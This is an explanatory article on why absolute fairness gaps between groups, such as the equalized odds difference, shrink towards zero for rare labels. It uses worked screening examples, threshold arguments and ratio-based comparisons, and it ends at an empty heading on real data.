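# Why absolute fairness gaps look near zero for rare labels, and when that makes them uninformative

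## What is an absolute fairness gap?

An absolute fairness gap is the size of the difference between a classifier's error rates in two groups of people. A classifier is a rule, usually a machine-learning model, that predicts whether a person has a condition, such as a disease, or will experience an event, such as a loan default. If a classifier for a disease wrongly flags 6% of healthy people in one group and 4% in another, the absolute gap is 2 percentage points. Researchers compute these gaps to check whether a classifier treats groups alike, usually groups that differ by race, sex or age, and they normally take a gap near zero as a good sign.

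That reading becomes less reliable when the event is rare. Prevalence is the share of a population or group that truly has the event, and a rare label is a target event with low prevalence, say one person in 1,000. For a rare label, the gap can be very close to zero even when one group's error rate is several times the other's.

### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers first compute a score for each person. Someone then chooses a threshold, the score above which the model flags a person. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder; with a threshold of 0.95, only the first does. The score need not be a probability, or even a good predictor. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, treats body mass index as a score for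 diabetes risk, which becomes a (poor) classifier when a doctor sets the threshold at 30.

A threshold of one half minimises expected loss only if a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad. Google warns against using it when they are not, and also when the label is rare, as when only 0.01% of emails are spam. Raising the threshold generally reduces both false alarms and correct detections, so every error rate depends on both the score and the threshold. Changing the threshold therefore also changes the gap between two error rates, even if the model stays the same.

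### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Once the model has flagged some people and passed over the rest, each person falls into one of four boxes. A true positive has the event and gets a flag. A false negative has the event and the model misses it. A false positive gets a flag without having the event, and a true negative has neither. "Positive" carries no praise here: it means only that the person has the event, or that the model predicts it. (Papers on lending sometimes call repayment the positive outcome and sometimes default, which swaps the meaning of the two errors and regularly confuses readers.)

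Four rates follow from these counts. The abbreviations TP, FN, FP and TN stand for the four outcomes in the order just given.

| Rate | Among whom | Share who | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or true positive rate | People with the event | get a flag | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False negative rate | People with the event | get no flag | FN / (TP + FN) |
| False positive rate | People without the event | get a flag | FP / (FP + TN) |
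| Positive predictive value | People with a flag | truly have the event | TP / (TP + FP) |

Sensitivity and the false negative rate add up to one, so either can be calculated from the other. Medical papers also use specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. As the second column shows, sensitivity and the two error rates are calculated among people who truly have or truly lack the condition, while positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have it. This is why clinicians generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, while predictive values change with the prevalence of the disease, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains.

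*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives an example in which the positive label, loan repayment, is common. There are 60 "orange" and 40 "blue" applicants. The model correctly predicts repayment for 28 of the 40 orange applicants who would repay, a sensitivity of 0.7, and for 8 of the 20 blue applicants who would, a sensitivity of 0.4. Twenty people in each group would default. The model wrongly predicts repayment for 8 of them in the orange group and 4 in the blue group, so the false positive rates are 0.4 and 0.2. (The paper's text swaps these two rates, but its counts are clear.) Positive predictive value is 28 out of 36 for orange applicants and 8 out of 12 for blue ones. The absolute gap is 0.3 in sensitivity and 0.2 in false positive rate, which is large enough to make it obvious that the model behaves differently in the two groups.

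### Equalized odds

The criterion behind most of these comparisons comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They require that the prediction be independent of group membership once one knows the true outcome, and they call this equalized odds. Write $Y$ for the true label (1 if the person has the event, 0 if not), $\hat{Y}$ for the model's decision and $A$ for the group. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups $a$ and $b$, the requirement is then

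$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

For $y=1$, this condition requires equal sensitivity across groups, and for $y=0$ it requires equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires only equal sensitivity.

Hardt and colleagues intended equalized odds as an improvement on demographic parity, an older criterion that requires a classifier to flag the same share of each group regardless of the true labels. If a disease is more common in one group, even a perfect test violates demographic parity, but a perfect test always satisfies equalized odds. Some useless models satisfy it too. A model that never flags anyone does so because its false positive rate and sensitivity are zero in every group. Equal error rates are evidence about how a model's mistakes are spread across groups, but they don't show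 how many mistakes it makes.

*Classification* argues that the spread matters because unequal error rates mean some groups bear more of the harm from misclassification, often groups that were already badly off. The chapter also gives the standard objection that when prevalence differs between groups, even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates for them, and forcing the rates to match makes the predictor worse for someone.

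### The relaxed version and its tolerance

Nobody can verify exact equality from data. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside because the relevant probabilities are easy to estimate when groups and labels are "reasonably well balanced", which a rare label by definition is not. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) took up the problem a year later. If the test data contain two true cases from one group and three from the other, the measured sensitivity can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. The two can agree only if the model catches every true case or none. Larger samples ease this, but even a perfect match in a sample almost never means a perfect match in the population.

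So Woodworth and colleagues replaced equality with a limit on the difference:

$$\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, Y=y) \right| \le \alpha.$$

The two quantities inside the maximum are the absolute gap in false positive rate and the absolute gap in sensitivity. The second is also the absolute gap in false negative rate, because the false negative rate is one minus the sensitivity. The tolerance $\alpha$ is the largest absolute gap that a test or training constraint accepts as fair.

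Other papers use different notation for the same idea. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018) uses $\gamma$ for the tolerance and has a separate inequality for each gap. This is equivalent to bounding the larger gap, which is within the tolerance only if both gaps are. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) score a classifier by the smallest tolerance it would satisfy, which gives a measurement instead of a pass-or-fail result.

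Woodworth and colleagues compare rates within each true label, and they explain why comparing shares of the whole population would not work. This choice matters a good deal for rare labels. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and a group's true cases make up one person in 1,000 of the population. If the criterion compared shares of the whole population, a model could miss every one of those cases and change the figures by only 0.001, well within the tolerance. Sensitivity divides by the number of true cases, so missing all of them lowers it to zero, and the gap reflects the full drop.

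Groups can also be compared by ratio instead of by subtraction. For the share of people whom a model accepts, the literature includes limits on both the difference and the ratio between groups. The ratio limit is often linked to the "80% rule" in American discrimination law. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, presents both limits and adds that the absolute difference doesn't show which group is worse off. For error rates, all the relaxed definitions above use differences.

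### Two gaps, one number

Software packages usually combine the two gaps into a single number. In Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, the equalized odds difference is by default the larger of the gaps in false positive rate and sensitivity, though users can choose the average instead. The R package yardstick also takes the maximum in *Equalized odds*, using specificity in place of the false positive rate, which gives the same result. The Python toolkit AIF360 offers the average of the two absolute gaps, as does IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* (2025), which ranges from 0 to 1, with 0 the best score. From here on, "equalized odds difference" means the maximum.

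The two summaries can differ quite a lot. Hilde Weerts's teaching text *Group Fairness Metrics* works through a model trained on invented hiring data. The false negative rate runs from 18.9% for men to 35.7% for non-binary applicants, a gap of 16.8 points. The false positive rate runs from 2.3% for non-binary applicants to 5.5% for men, a gap of 3.3 points. The maximum is thus 16.8 points and the average about 10. Weerts calls the false positive rates "relatively similar", and by subtraction they are, although the highest is 2.4 times the lowest. (One should not lean on that 2.4: the non-binary figure comes from two people out of 88.)

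AIF360 also has a variant that averages the signed differences, so they can cancel. If one group's false positive rate is 10 points higher and its sensitivity is 10 points lower, the average is zero even though the group fares worse on both kinds of error. One contributor to a Fairlearn discussion objected to averaging even the absolute differences, because a very low false positive rate could "make up" for a very high false negative rate, and preferred that people compute the two separately.

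Medical statisticians have come to a similar view. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) collected 63 fairness metrics from 42 studies and found that 33 of the metrics depend on a threshold. They advise against equalized odds as a combined metric because combining its components makes it unclear what the metric measures, but they see some use in reporting the components separately, side by side. Equal opportunity and equalized odds are still the most common ways of making fairness concrete in clinical prediction, according to the review *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*.

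### A worked example

In this example, a model screens two groups, A and B, for a disease with a prevalence of 0.1%. Each group has 100,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The model's sensitivity is 90% in both groups, but its false positive rate is 0.1% in group A and 0.5% in group B. The counts below are rounded to whole people.

Group A:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
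| Does not have it | 100 | 99,800 | 99,900 |
| Total | 190 | 99,810 | 100,000 |

Group B:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 500 | 99,400 | 99,900 |
| Total | 590 | 99,410 | 100,000 |

The example is simplified so that prevalence and sensitivity are the same in both groups. The usual explanation for unequal error rates, that the disease is more common in one group, therefore does not apply. A and B differ only in the second row of each table.

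Sensitivity is 90% in both groups, so the gaps in sensitivity and false negative rate are zero. The false positive rates are 0.5% and 0.1%, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. On a scale from 0 to 1, the equalized odds difference is 0.004, and the average of the sensitivity and false positive rate gaps is 0.002. The loan model of Garg and colleagues had an equalized odds difference of 0.3, seventy-five times as large. In their experiments on outcomes as common as being employed, Cruz and Hardt varied the tolerance in steps of 0.01, so the whole gap between A and B is smaller than one step.

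The rate ratio divides one group's rate by the other's instead of subtracting them. Here it is 0.5% divided by 0.1%, or 5, so the model wrongly flags healthy people in group B five times as often as those in group A. It tells 500 healthy people in group B that they may be ill, compared with 100 in group A, which is the same size. The absolute gap, which is the usual measure, is only 0.4 percentage points.

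## Why do the gaps shrink when the event is rare?

At first glance, rarity shouldn't shrink the gaps, because each error rate covers only people with the same true label, and prevalence appears in neither formula. If a test with a fixed threshold wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in one group and 15% in another, the gap is 5 percentage points whether the disease affects one person in ten or one in 1,000. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes a real test that has 98% sensitivity and 16% specificity at any prevalence, as long as the cutoff doesn't change.

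Real tests follow this rule only roughly, because their accuracy varies with the mix of people who take them, which doctors call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every extra point of prevalence. If that slope held, a drop in prevalence from 10% to 0.1% would lower the false positive rate by 1 to 5 points. But the link is too inconsistent to explain gaps that are reliably near zero.

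The better explanation is that people usually raise the threshold when the event is rare, because the test often needs a much higher one to be useful. A high threshold pushes every group's false positive rate towards zero, which shrinks the gaps between groups. Separately, some popular fairness measures count errors as a share of the whole population, so the few true cases hardly affect them.

### Why a rare event needs a high threshold

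Among 100,000 people with a prevalence of 10%, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 9,000 ill people and 4,500 healthy ones, so two in three flags are right. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it flags 90 ill people and 4,995 healthy ones, and fewer than 2% of its flags are right. Few hospitals would act on alerts that are so often wrong. Hospitals would raise the threshold, which would lower both the sensitivity and the false positive rate, even though neither is defined in terms of prevalence.

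Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that shows how far the false positive rate has to fall. It takes only a few steps to derive. Let $p$ be the prevalence in a group of $N$ people, and write PPV for positive predictive value, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. The group has $pN$ true cases, of which the model catches $pN(1-\text{FNR})$. If a share PPV of all flags is right, each correct flag comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people without the event gives

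$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

The first factor is the odds of the event, which nearly equal the prevalence when the label is rare. The second is the number of false alarms per true alarm, and the third is sensitivity.

Suppose a hospital requires at least 20% of the flags in each group to be correct. That allows at most four false alarms for each correct flag, so the second factor is at most 4. The third is at most 1. With a prevalence of 0.1%, the false positive rate in any group is at most 0.001/0.999 × 4, or about 0.4%. A group of 100,000 people would have 100 cases, so there can be at most 400 false alarms among the 99,900 healthy people.

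This also limits the gap. Since no rate can go below zero, the difference between two rates never exceeds the larger one. The absolute gap in false positive rate therefore cannot exceed 0.4 points, however unevenly the false alarms fall. (Group B in the earlier worked example misses the 20% requirement. Only 90 of its 590 flags are right, about 15%, which is how its false positive rate reaches 0.5%.)

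The table gives the highest possible false positive rate, and so the widest possible gap, for other combinations. It assumes the same prevalence in every group.

| Prevalence | At least 50% of flags right | At least 20% right | At least 5% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 44.4% | no limit |
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 19.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.40% | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.19% |

Chouldechova was writing about a much more common event, reoffending by criminal defendants. COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates this risk, and in data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because the prevalences differ, the identity implies that a score with equal predictive value in both groups cannot also have equal error rates in both, which is one version of the impossibility theorem. If a score had a predictive value and a sensitivity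 of 60% in both groups (round numbers, not COMPAS's own), its false positive rates would be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. If both prevalences were a thousand times lower and nothing else changed, the rates would be 0.020% and 0.016%, and the gap would shrink from 16 percentage points to less than 0.005.

Counting flags per true case also shows why rare events call for a high threshold. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) gives this ratio as sensitivity plus the false positive rate times $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1% the multiplier is 999, so each 0.1 percentage point of false positive rate adds about one flag per true case. The false positive rate therefore has to stay within a few tenths of a percent if the number of flags is to be even roughly comparable to the number of cases.

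### Limits on the number of alerts

The constraint is often capacity. A clinic can follow up only a limited number of patients, whatever share of the flags is correct. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, treat this as normal in applied work, where an organisation has $k$ loans to give or $k$ interviews to offer. They prove that for a well-calibrated classifier, one whose scores match people's actual risks, a smaller $k$ means a higher positive predictive value. A tight limit on alerts therefore tends to lower the false positive rate, just as a direct requirement on predictive value does.

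A limit on the number of flags also caps the false positive rate directly. Suppose a health system can flag at most 0.5% of one million people, or 5,000 people, and 999,000 of the million will not have the event. Even if every flag were wrong, the false positive rate for the whole population would be 5,000 out of 999,000, or just over 0.5%.

The cap is much looser for a small group. If a tenth of the population belongs to a minority, that minority has 99,900 healthy members, and all 5,000 flags could fall on them under the limit. Their false positive rate would then be about 5%, against zero for everyone else. If the minority instead got half of the flags and nearly all flags were wrong, the rates would be about 2.5% and 0.3%. A required predictive value allows similar gaps if it applies only to the population as a whole. With 1,000 cases and a predictive value of 20%, there could be 4,000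 false alarms, and if they all fell on the minority, its false positive rate would be 4%.

So the gap in false positive rate is guaranteed to be small only when the requirement holds within each group, or when no group is small. Otherwise the gap can still be several points, and an auditor who finds a small gap learns something about how the flags are spread across groups.

### The false negative gap

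None of this limits the gap in false negative rate. That rate is missed cases divided by all true cases, and both counts fall when the event is rare. For example, two groups of 100,000 people might have 100 cases each, and the model might catch 90 cases in one group and 40 in the other, with 60 false alarms in each. Its predictive values are then 60% and 40%, both above the 20% requirement. Its false positive rate is 0.06% in both groups, so that gap is zero, but its false negative rates are 10% and 60%, a gap of 50 points. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps, 0.5.

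Two groups can have the same sensitivity because the model works equally well for both. Otherwise, the gap is guaranteed to be small only when both sensitivities are near 0 or both are near 1. The high threshold that comes with a rare event can push sensitivity towards 0, but rarity itself does not push it towards either extreme.

Suppose a model gives healthy people scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group A and on 0.3 in group B. Ill people's scores have the same spread but are centred on 3 in group A and on 2.5 in group B, so the model separates the ill from the healthy less well in group B. Only the threshold changes from row to row.

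| Threshold | FPR in A | FPR in B | FPR gap, points | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Sensitivity gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 24.2% | 8.3 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.2 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.347% | 0.21 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.011% | 0.008 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 9.2 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.00013% | 0.0001 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 |

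As the threshold rises, the false positive gap shrinks at every step. The sensitivity gap first widens to 19 percentage points and closes only when the model finds almost no cases in either group. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the lowest threshold that gives both groups a positive predictive value of at least 20% is just above 3.5. At that threshold, the false positive gap is about 0.04 points and the sensitivity gap is between 14 and 15 points. The exact numbers depend on the curves, but the pattern is common.

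One result that might seem to contradict this comes from counting very small numbers. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) listed every way 56 people in two groups could fall into the four outcome boxes, about 553 million combinations, and treated them all as equally likely. The rarer the positive label, the more often the sensitivity gap was exactly zero. With a single true case in each group, for example, two of the four possible results give a gap of zero and the other two give a gap of 100 points. The researchers warn that such a small total may exaggerate the frequency of perfect scores.

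In the same exercise, a false positive gap of exactly zero became more likely when few people were *without* the event, the opposite of the rare-label case. The exercise counts all combinations equally, so it doesn't account for raising the threshold to keep the flags useful. Without that step, a rare label does not make the false positive gap vanish.

Brzezinski and colleagues also trained six kinds of classifier to predict high income from census data, using samples of 1,100 people in which the share of high earners ranged from 1% to 99%. The sensitivity gap became erratic at the lowest shares. This is expected because a third of each sample was used for testing, and at a 1% share that third contains about four high earners.

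### A model that flags nobody

The model in the bottom row of the table is close to one that flags nobody. A model that flags nobody satisfies equalized odds, with both gaps exactly zero. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it is also 99.9% accurate, because it is wrong only about the people who are ill.

The model from the earlier worked example found 90 of the 100 cases in each group, and made 110 errors per 100,000 people in group A and 510 in group B. A model that flags nobody makes only 100 errors in each group. It therefore has better accuracy, and it also has a smaller equalized odds difference, even though it misses all 200 ill people. Positive predictive value doesn't help either, because there are no flags to divide by.

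Theorists usually set this case aside. Miconi calls models that always give the same answer trivial and excludes them from the proof. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) instead includes a constant classifier among the candidates to guarantee that at least one model satisfies its fairness constraints. Such a model's poor accuracy would be obvious with a common label, but its accuracy looks excellent when the label is rare, so one has to check sensitivity itself, not just the gap in sensitivity.

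### Screening tests, where the gap stays visible

A screening programme for a rare condition may still set a low threshold and accept many false alarms if a missed case does serious harm and a second test is cheap and safe. Suppose the first test catches 95% of cases in both groups but has false positive rates of 10% and 15%, a gap of 5 percentage points. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it finds 95 of the 100 cases in each group of 100,000 and wrongly flags 9,990 healthy people in one group and 14,985 in the other. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged in either group have the condition, so the caps above don't apply.

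Breast screening is a roughly similar case. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, 143 of 89,855 Korean women had breast cancer within a year of their first screening, a prevalence of about 0.16%. Radiologists and an AI system found similar numbers of cancers, about 1.1 per 1,000 examinations. If at least 20% of recalled women had to have cancer, a programme that found cancer at that rate could recall at most about 0.55% of the women it screened.

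American clinics recall far more women. *Outcomes by Race in Breast Cancer Screening With Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* reports that radiologists recalled 8.1% of women after ordinary digital mammography and 7.3% after tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional version. After ordinary mammography, they recalled 7.9% of White women, 8.7% of Black women and 8.8% of Asian women. Among women in their sixties, the rates were 6.9% for White women, 8.3% for Black women and 9.6% for Asian women. These rates include women with cancer, but so few women have it that the false positive rates must be close to the recall rates. The widest of these gaps, 2.8 points, is several times the largest gap possible under the 20% requirement.

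AI systems can show the same thing. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers mammograms of women with earlier breast surgery or with a biopsy clip, a small marker that doctors leave in the breast. Among women with only a clip and no cancer, the system gave a high risk score to 101 of 1,660 examinations of White women (6.1%) and 91 of 926 examinations of other women (9.8%), a gap in false positive rates of 3.7 points. In the surgery group, the rates were 6.5% and 8.6%, a gap of 2.1 points. Neither gap is near zero, but race may not account for the whole difference, because the rates are not adjusted for age and the women with false positives were older on average.

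### Measures that weight errors by prevalence

So far each rate has had its proper denominator. Many audits also compare groups on overall error, the share of all people whom the model gets wrong. Here prevalence comes in directly:

$$\text{overall error} = p \times \text{FNR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}.$$

Suppose the false positive rates are equal but sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in the other. The model misses 10% of cases in the first group and 20% in the second. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this difference adds only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 percentage points to the gap in overall error. At a prevalence of 50%, it would add 5 percentage points.

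*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* rewrites accuracy, which is one minus overall error, as specificity plus $p$ times the difference between sensitivity and specificity. When a disease is rare, $p$ is small, so accuracy nearly equals specificity. At our prevalence, going from finding no cases to finding all of them raises accuracy by only 0.1 points. A small difference in false positive rate can also cancel a difference in sensitivity. In the example, the group with the lower sensitivity would have the same overall error as the other if its false positive rate were 0.01 points lower.

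Brzezinski and colleagues also found that, of the six measures they studied, the gaps in accuracy and in the share flagged were the most stable as the label became rarer. They count that stability as a desirable property. For a rare label, though, both gaps are stable largely because the true cases have so little influence on them.

The share flagged is what demographic parity compares, and *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) writes it as

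$$\text{share flagged} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}.$$

The paper separates three sources of a gap in the share of people flagged: differences in sensitivity, false positive rate and prevalence. The total gap alone is not enough to work out the sensitivity gap. When the label is rare, the total can be zero even if the model finds every case in one group and none in the other. For example, two groups of 100,000 people might have 100 cases each. In the first, the model flags all 100 cases and 400 healthy people. In the second, it flags no cases and 500 healthy people. It flags 0.5% of each group, so demographic parity holds. The sensitivity gap is 100 points, but the gap in overall error is only 0.2 points and the gap in false positive rate is 0.1.

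Elzayn and Goldin (2026) generalize this weighting in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. They use a single equation to relate a model's accuracy to several kinds of unfairness, with separate weights for the sensitivity gap and the false positive gap. Each weight depends on how common the corresponding true label is and how evenly the groups are represented among the people who have it. For two groups of equal size, each with a prevalence of 0.1%, the weights are 0.00025 for the sensitivity gap and 0.24975 for the false positive gap, a ratio of 1 to 999. The weighted gaps keep their signs, so they can offset each other, and they cancel exactly in the example with 500 flags per group. Elzayn and Goldin stress that the equation describes how the measures are related and doesn't make such offsets ethically acceptable.

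Weighting errors by prevalence makes sense when the question is how many people the model gets wrong. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, which draws on tuberculosis testing, argues that prevalence determines how many cases a test misses and how many healthy people get unnecessary treatment, whatever its sensitivity and specificity. In a group of 100,000 with 100 cases, a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% means ten more missed cases. But similar overall error in two groups doesn't show that ill people in both are equally likely to be diagnosed. Overall error also counts a missed tuberculosis case and a false alarm as equally bad, which few doctors would accept.

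### Subgroup definitions that multiply the gap

Some definitions start with conditional error rates but then multiply them by how common the event is. The best known comes from Kearns and colleagues, who wanted to stop a model from looking fair on each attribute separately while being unfair to combinations of them. In their example, a model flags only black men and white women. It flags half of each sex and half of each race, but every black man and no black woman.

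To catch this, they check a very large number of subgroups. For each subgroup $g$, they take the difference between its false positive rate and the rate for the whole population, and require

$$P(\text{in } g \text{ and without the event}) \times \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_g \right| \le \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the tolerance. The first term is the share of the whole population that belongs to the subgroup and lacks the event. Its purpose is statistical: nobody can estimate error rates reliably for every tiny subgroup, so the definition lets an auditor disregard the smallest ones.

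For false positives and a rare label, this term is roughly the size of the subgroup, since nearly everyone lacks the event. Kearns and colleagues treat false negatives as symmetric and don't work them out separately. For false negatives, the first term becomes the share of the population that belongs to the subgroup *and has the event*. If the subgroup makes up a tenth of the population and the prevalence is 0.1%, that share is 0.0001. The model could miss every case in the subgroup and find every case elsewhere, and the product would still be below 0.0001. Even for the largest possible subgroup, the product could not exceed the prevalence, 0.001, so a tolerance of 0.001 or more would rule out nothing. In their experiments, the label applied to about 30% of the data and the tolerance ranged from 0 to 0.029. That range makes sense for a common label, but most of it would not constrain false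 negatives at a prevalence of 0.1%.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, also object to the weighting, but because it discounts small minorities. They consider a model that gives the positive outcome to 80% of one group and 10% of another. If the groups are the same size, the weighted gap in the share who get that outcome is 0.175. If the second group is 1% of the population, the gap is about 0.007, although the model treats its members no better. A rare label shrinks the gap further, because a small group's few true cases are a tiny fraction of the whole population.

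Foulds and colleagues accept the statistical reason for the weight and note that dropping it would lose the guarantees that a result from a sample carries over to the population. That loss is serious for false negatives on a rare label. In a test set of 100,000 people with a prevalence of 0.1%, the auditor has to estimate sensitivity for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population from about ten true cases.

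## How large a relative disparity can a small gap hide?

In the earlier bell-curve example, raising the threshold from 1 to 5 shrank the false positive gap from 8.3 percentage points to 0.0001. But the relative disparity, measured as the ratio of group B's false positive rate to group A's, tripled from 1.5 to about 4.5.

*Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) shows in a few lines of algebra that any absolute gap above zero, however small, is compatible with a relative disparity of almost any size.

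### One gap, many ratios

Let $M_0$ and $M_1$ be the same error rate, for instance the false positive rate, in two groups. Yeh and colleagues compare these two measures:

$$\varepsilon_d = |M_1 - M_0|, \qquad \varepsilon_r = 1 - \min\left\{\frac{M_1}{M_0}, \frac{M_0}{M_1}\right\}.$$

The first measure is the absolute gap. The second, the relative gap, is one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, and is defined as zero if both rates are zero. On both measures, zero means the rates are equal. The relative gap carries the same information as the rate ratio. It is 0.5 if one group's rate is twice the other's, 0.8 if it is five times the other's, and 1 if one group has errors and the other has none.

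Suppose $M_1$ is the larger rate. Then the smaller ratio is $M_0/M_1$, and

$$\varepsilon_r = 1 - \frac{M_0}{M_1} = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{M_1} = \frac{\varepsilon_d}{\max\{M_0, M_1\}}.$$

The relative gap $\varepsilon_r$ is therefore the absolute gap $\varepsilon_d$ divided by the larger rate. No rate exceeds 1, so $\varepsilon_r$ is at least $\varepsilon_d$. It is at most 1, because the difference between two rates cannot exceed the larger one. For a given $\varepsilon_d$, every value of $\varepsilon_r$ in between is possible, since the larger rate can lie anywhere from $\varepsilon_d$ to 1.

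The table shows how large the relative disparity can be when the absolute gap is 0.4 percentage points, as it is between groups A and B in the worked example on disease screening.

| Larger rate | Smaller rate | Relative gap | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.6% | 0.008 | 1.008 |
| 10% | 9.6% | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.41% | 0.01% | 0.98 | 41 |
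| 0.4% | 0% | 1 | no finite value |

If the relative gap is within some tolerance, the absolute gap must be within it too. (The paper prints one inequality the wrong way round when it says this, but its theorem is clear.) The converse is false, because a model can satisfy a very strict limit on the absolute gap and still violate any limit below 1 on the relative gap.

In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) makes the same point by writing the rate ratio as one plus the gap divided by the smaller rate. A gap of 0.01 gives a ratio of 1.02 when the rates are 0.51 and 0.50, but a ratio of 2 when they are 0.02 and 0.01. For a fixed gap, the ratio grows without limit as the smaller rate approaches zero. A bound on the gap therefore doesn't bound the ratio unless the smaller rate is also known to stay above some floor. Than adds that a new version of a model can reduce errors in both groups and still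 widen the relative disparity. If the error rates fall from 4% and 2% to 0.5% and 0.1%, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.4, but the ratio rises from 2 to 5. The ratio alone doesn't show that both groups improved.

A stricter threshold can have a far larger effect than in the bell-curve example. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) models a system that checks people against 100 suspicious attributes, such as places they have visited, and flags anyone who matches at least three. Innocent residents of one neighbourhood match each attribute by chance 2% of the time, compared with 0.5% in another, because the police watch the first more closely. The system flags 32.3% of innocent people in the first neighbourhood and 1.4% in the second, a gap of 31 percentage points and a ratio of more than 20.

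That gap would be hard to overlook. But if the system required seven matches, Pollanen's formula would give false positive rates of about 0.45% and 0.0001%, a gap of less than half a point but a ratio of about 4,500. The system would flag roughly 450 innocent people in one neighbourhood and probably nobody in the other.

### Why rates near zero leave so much room

In practice an auditor often knows roughly where the rates lie. Suppose both are between $a$ and $b$. Yeh and colleagues show that the relative gap must then satisfy

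$$\frac{\varepsilon_d}{b} \le \varepsilon_r \le \frac{\varepsilon_d}{a + \varepsilon_d}.$$

The two ends come from placing the same gap at the top and bottom of the interval. The relative gap is smallest when the rates are as high as possible, at $b - \varepsilon_d$ and $b$, and largest when they are as low as possible, at $a$ and $a + \varepsilon_d$.

Two of the plotted intervals have the same width but very different positions. If both rates lie between 0.85 and 0.94, a gap of 0.05 implies a relative gap between 0.053 and 0.056, so the gap alone is nearly enough to calculate the ratio. If both rates lie between 0.01 and 0.10, the same gap implies a relative gap anywhere from 0.50 to 0.83, which means one group's rate could be anywhere from two to six times the other's.

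The range widens as $a$ approaches zero because the upper end rises while the lower end stays fixed. For the earlier gap of 0.4 points, with neither rate above 1%, the lower end is 0.4. The upper end is 0.44 if $a$ is 0.5%, 0.80 if $a$ is 0.1% and 0.98 if $a$ is 0.01%. When $a$ is zero, the upper end is 1 for any gap.

For rare labels, the lower end lets an auditor who knows a cap on the false positive rates turn a gap that looks negligible into a minimum relative disparity. At a prevalence of 0.1%, for example, requiring at least 20% of flags in each group to be right keeps every false positive rate below about 0.4%, as calculated earlier. A gap of 0.1 points then implies a relative gap of at least 0.25, so one group's rate is at least a third higher than the other's.

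Yeh and colleagues also point out that the choice of measure hardly matters when $a$ is close to $b$ in relative terms. The midpoint of the range of possible relative gaps is then a good estimate of the true one, with an error of at most $(1 - a/b)/2$. An algebra slip makes this bound looser than necessary, and the exact worst error is $(1 - \sqrt{a/b})^2/2$. For rates between 0.85 and 0.94, the estimate is almost perfect. When $a$ is zero, the error can be as large as 0.5, which makes the estimate useless.

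### What happened with real data

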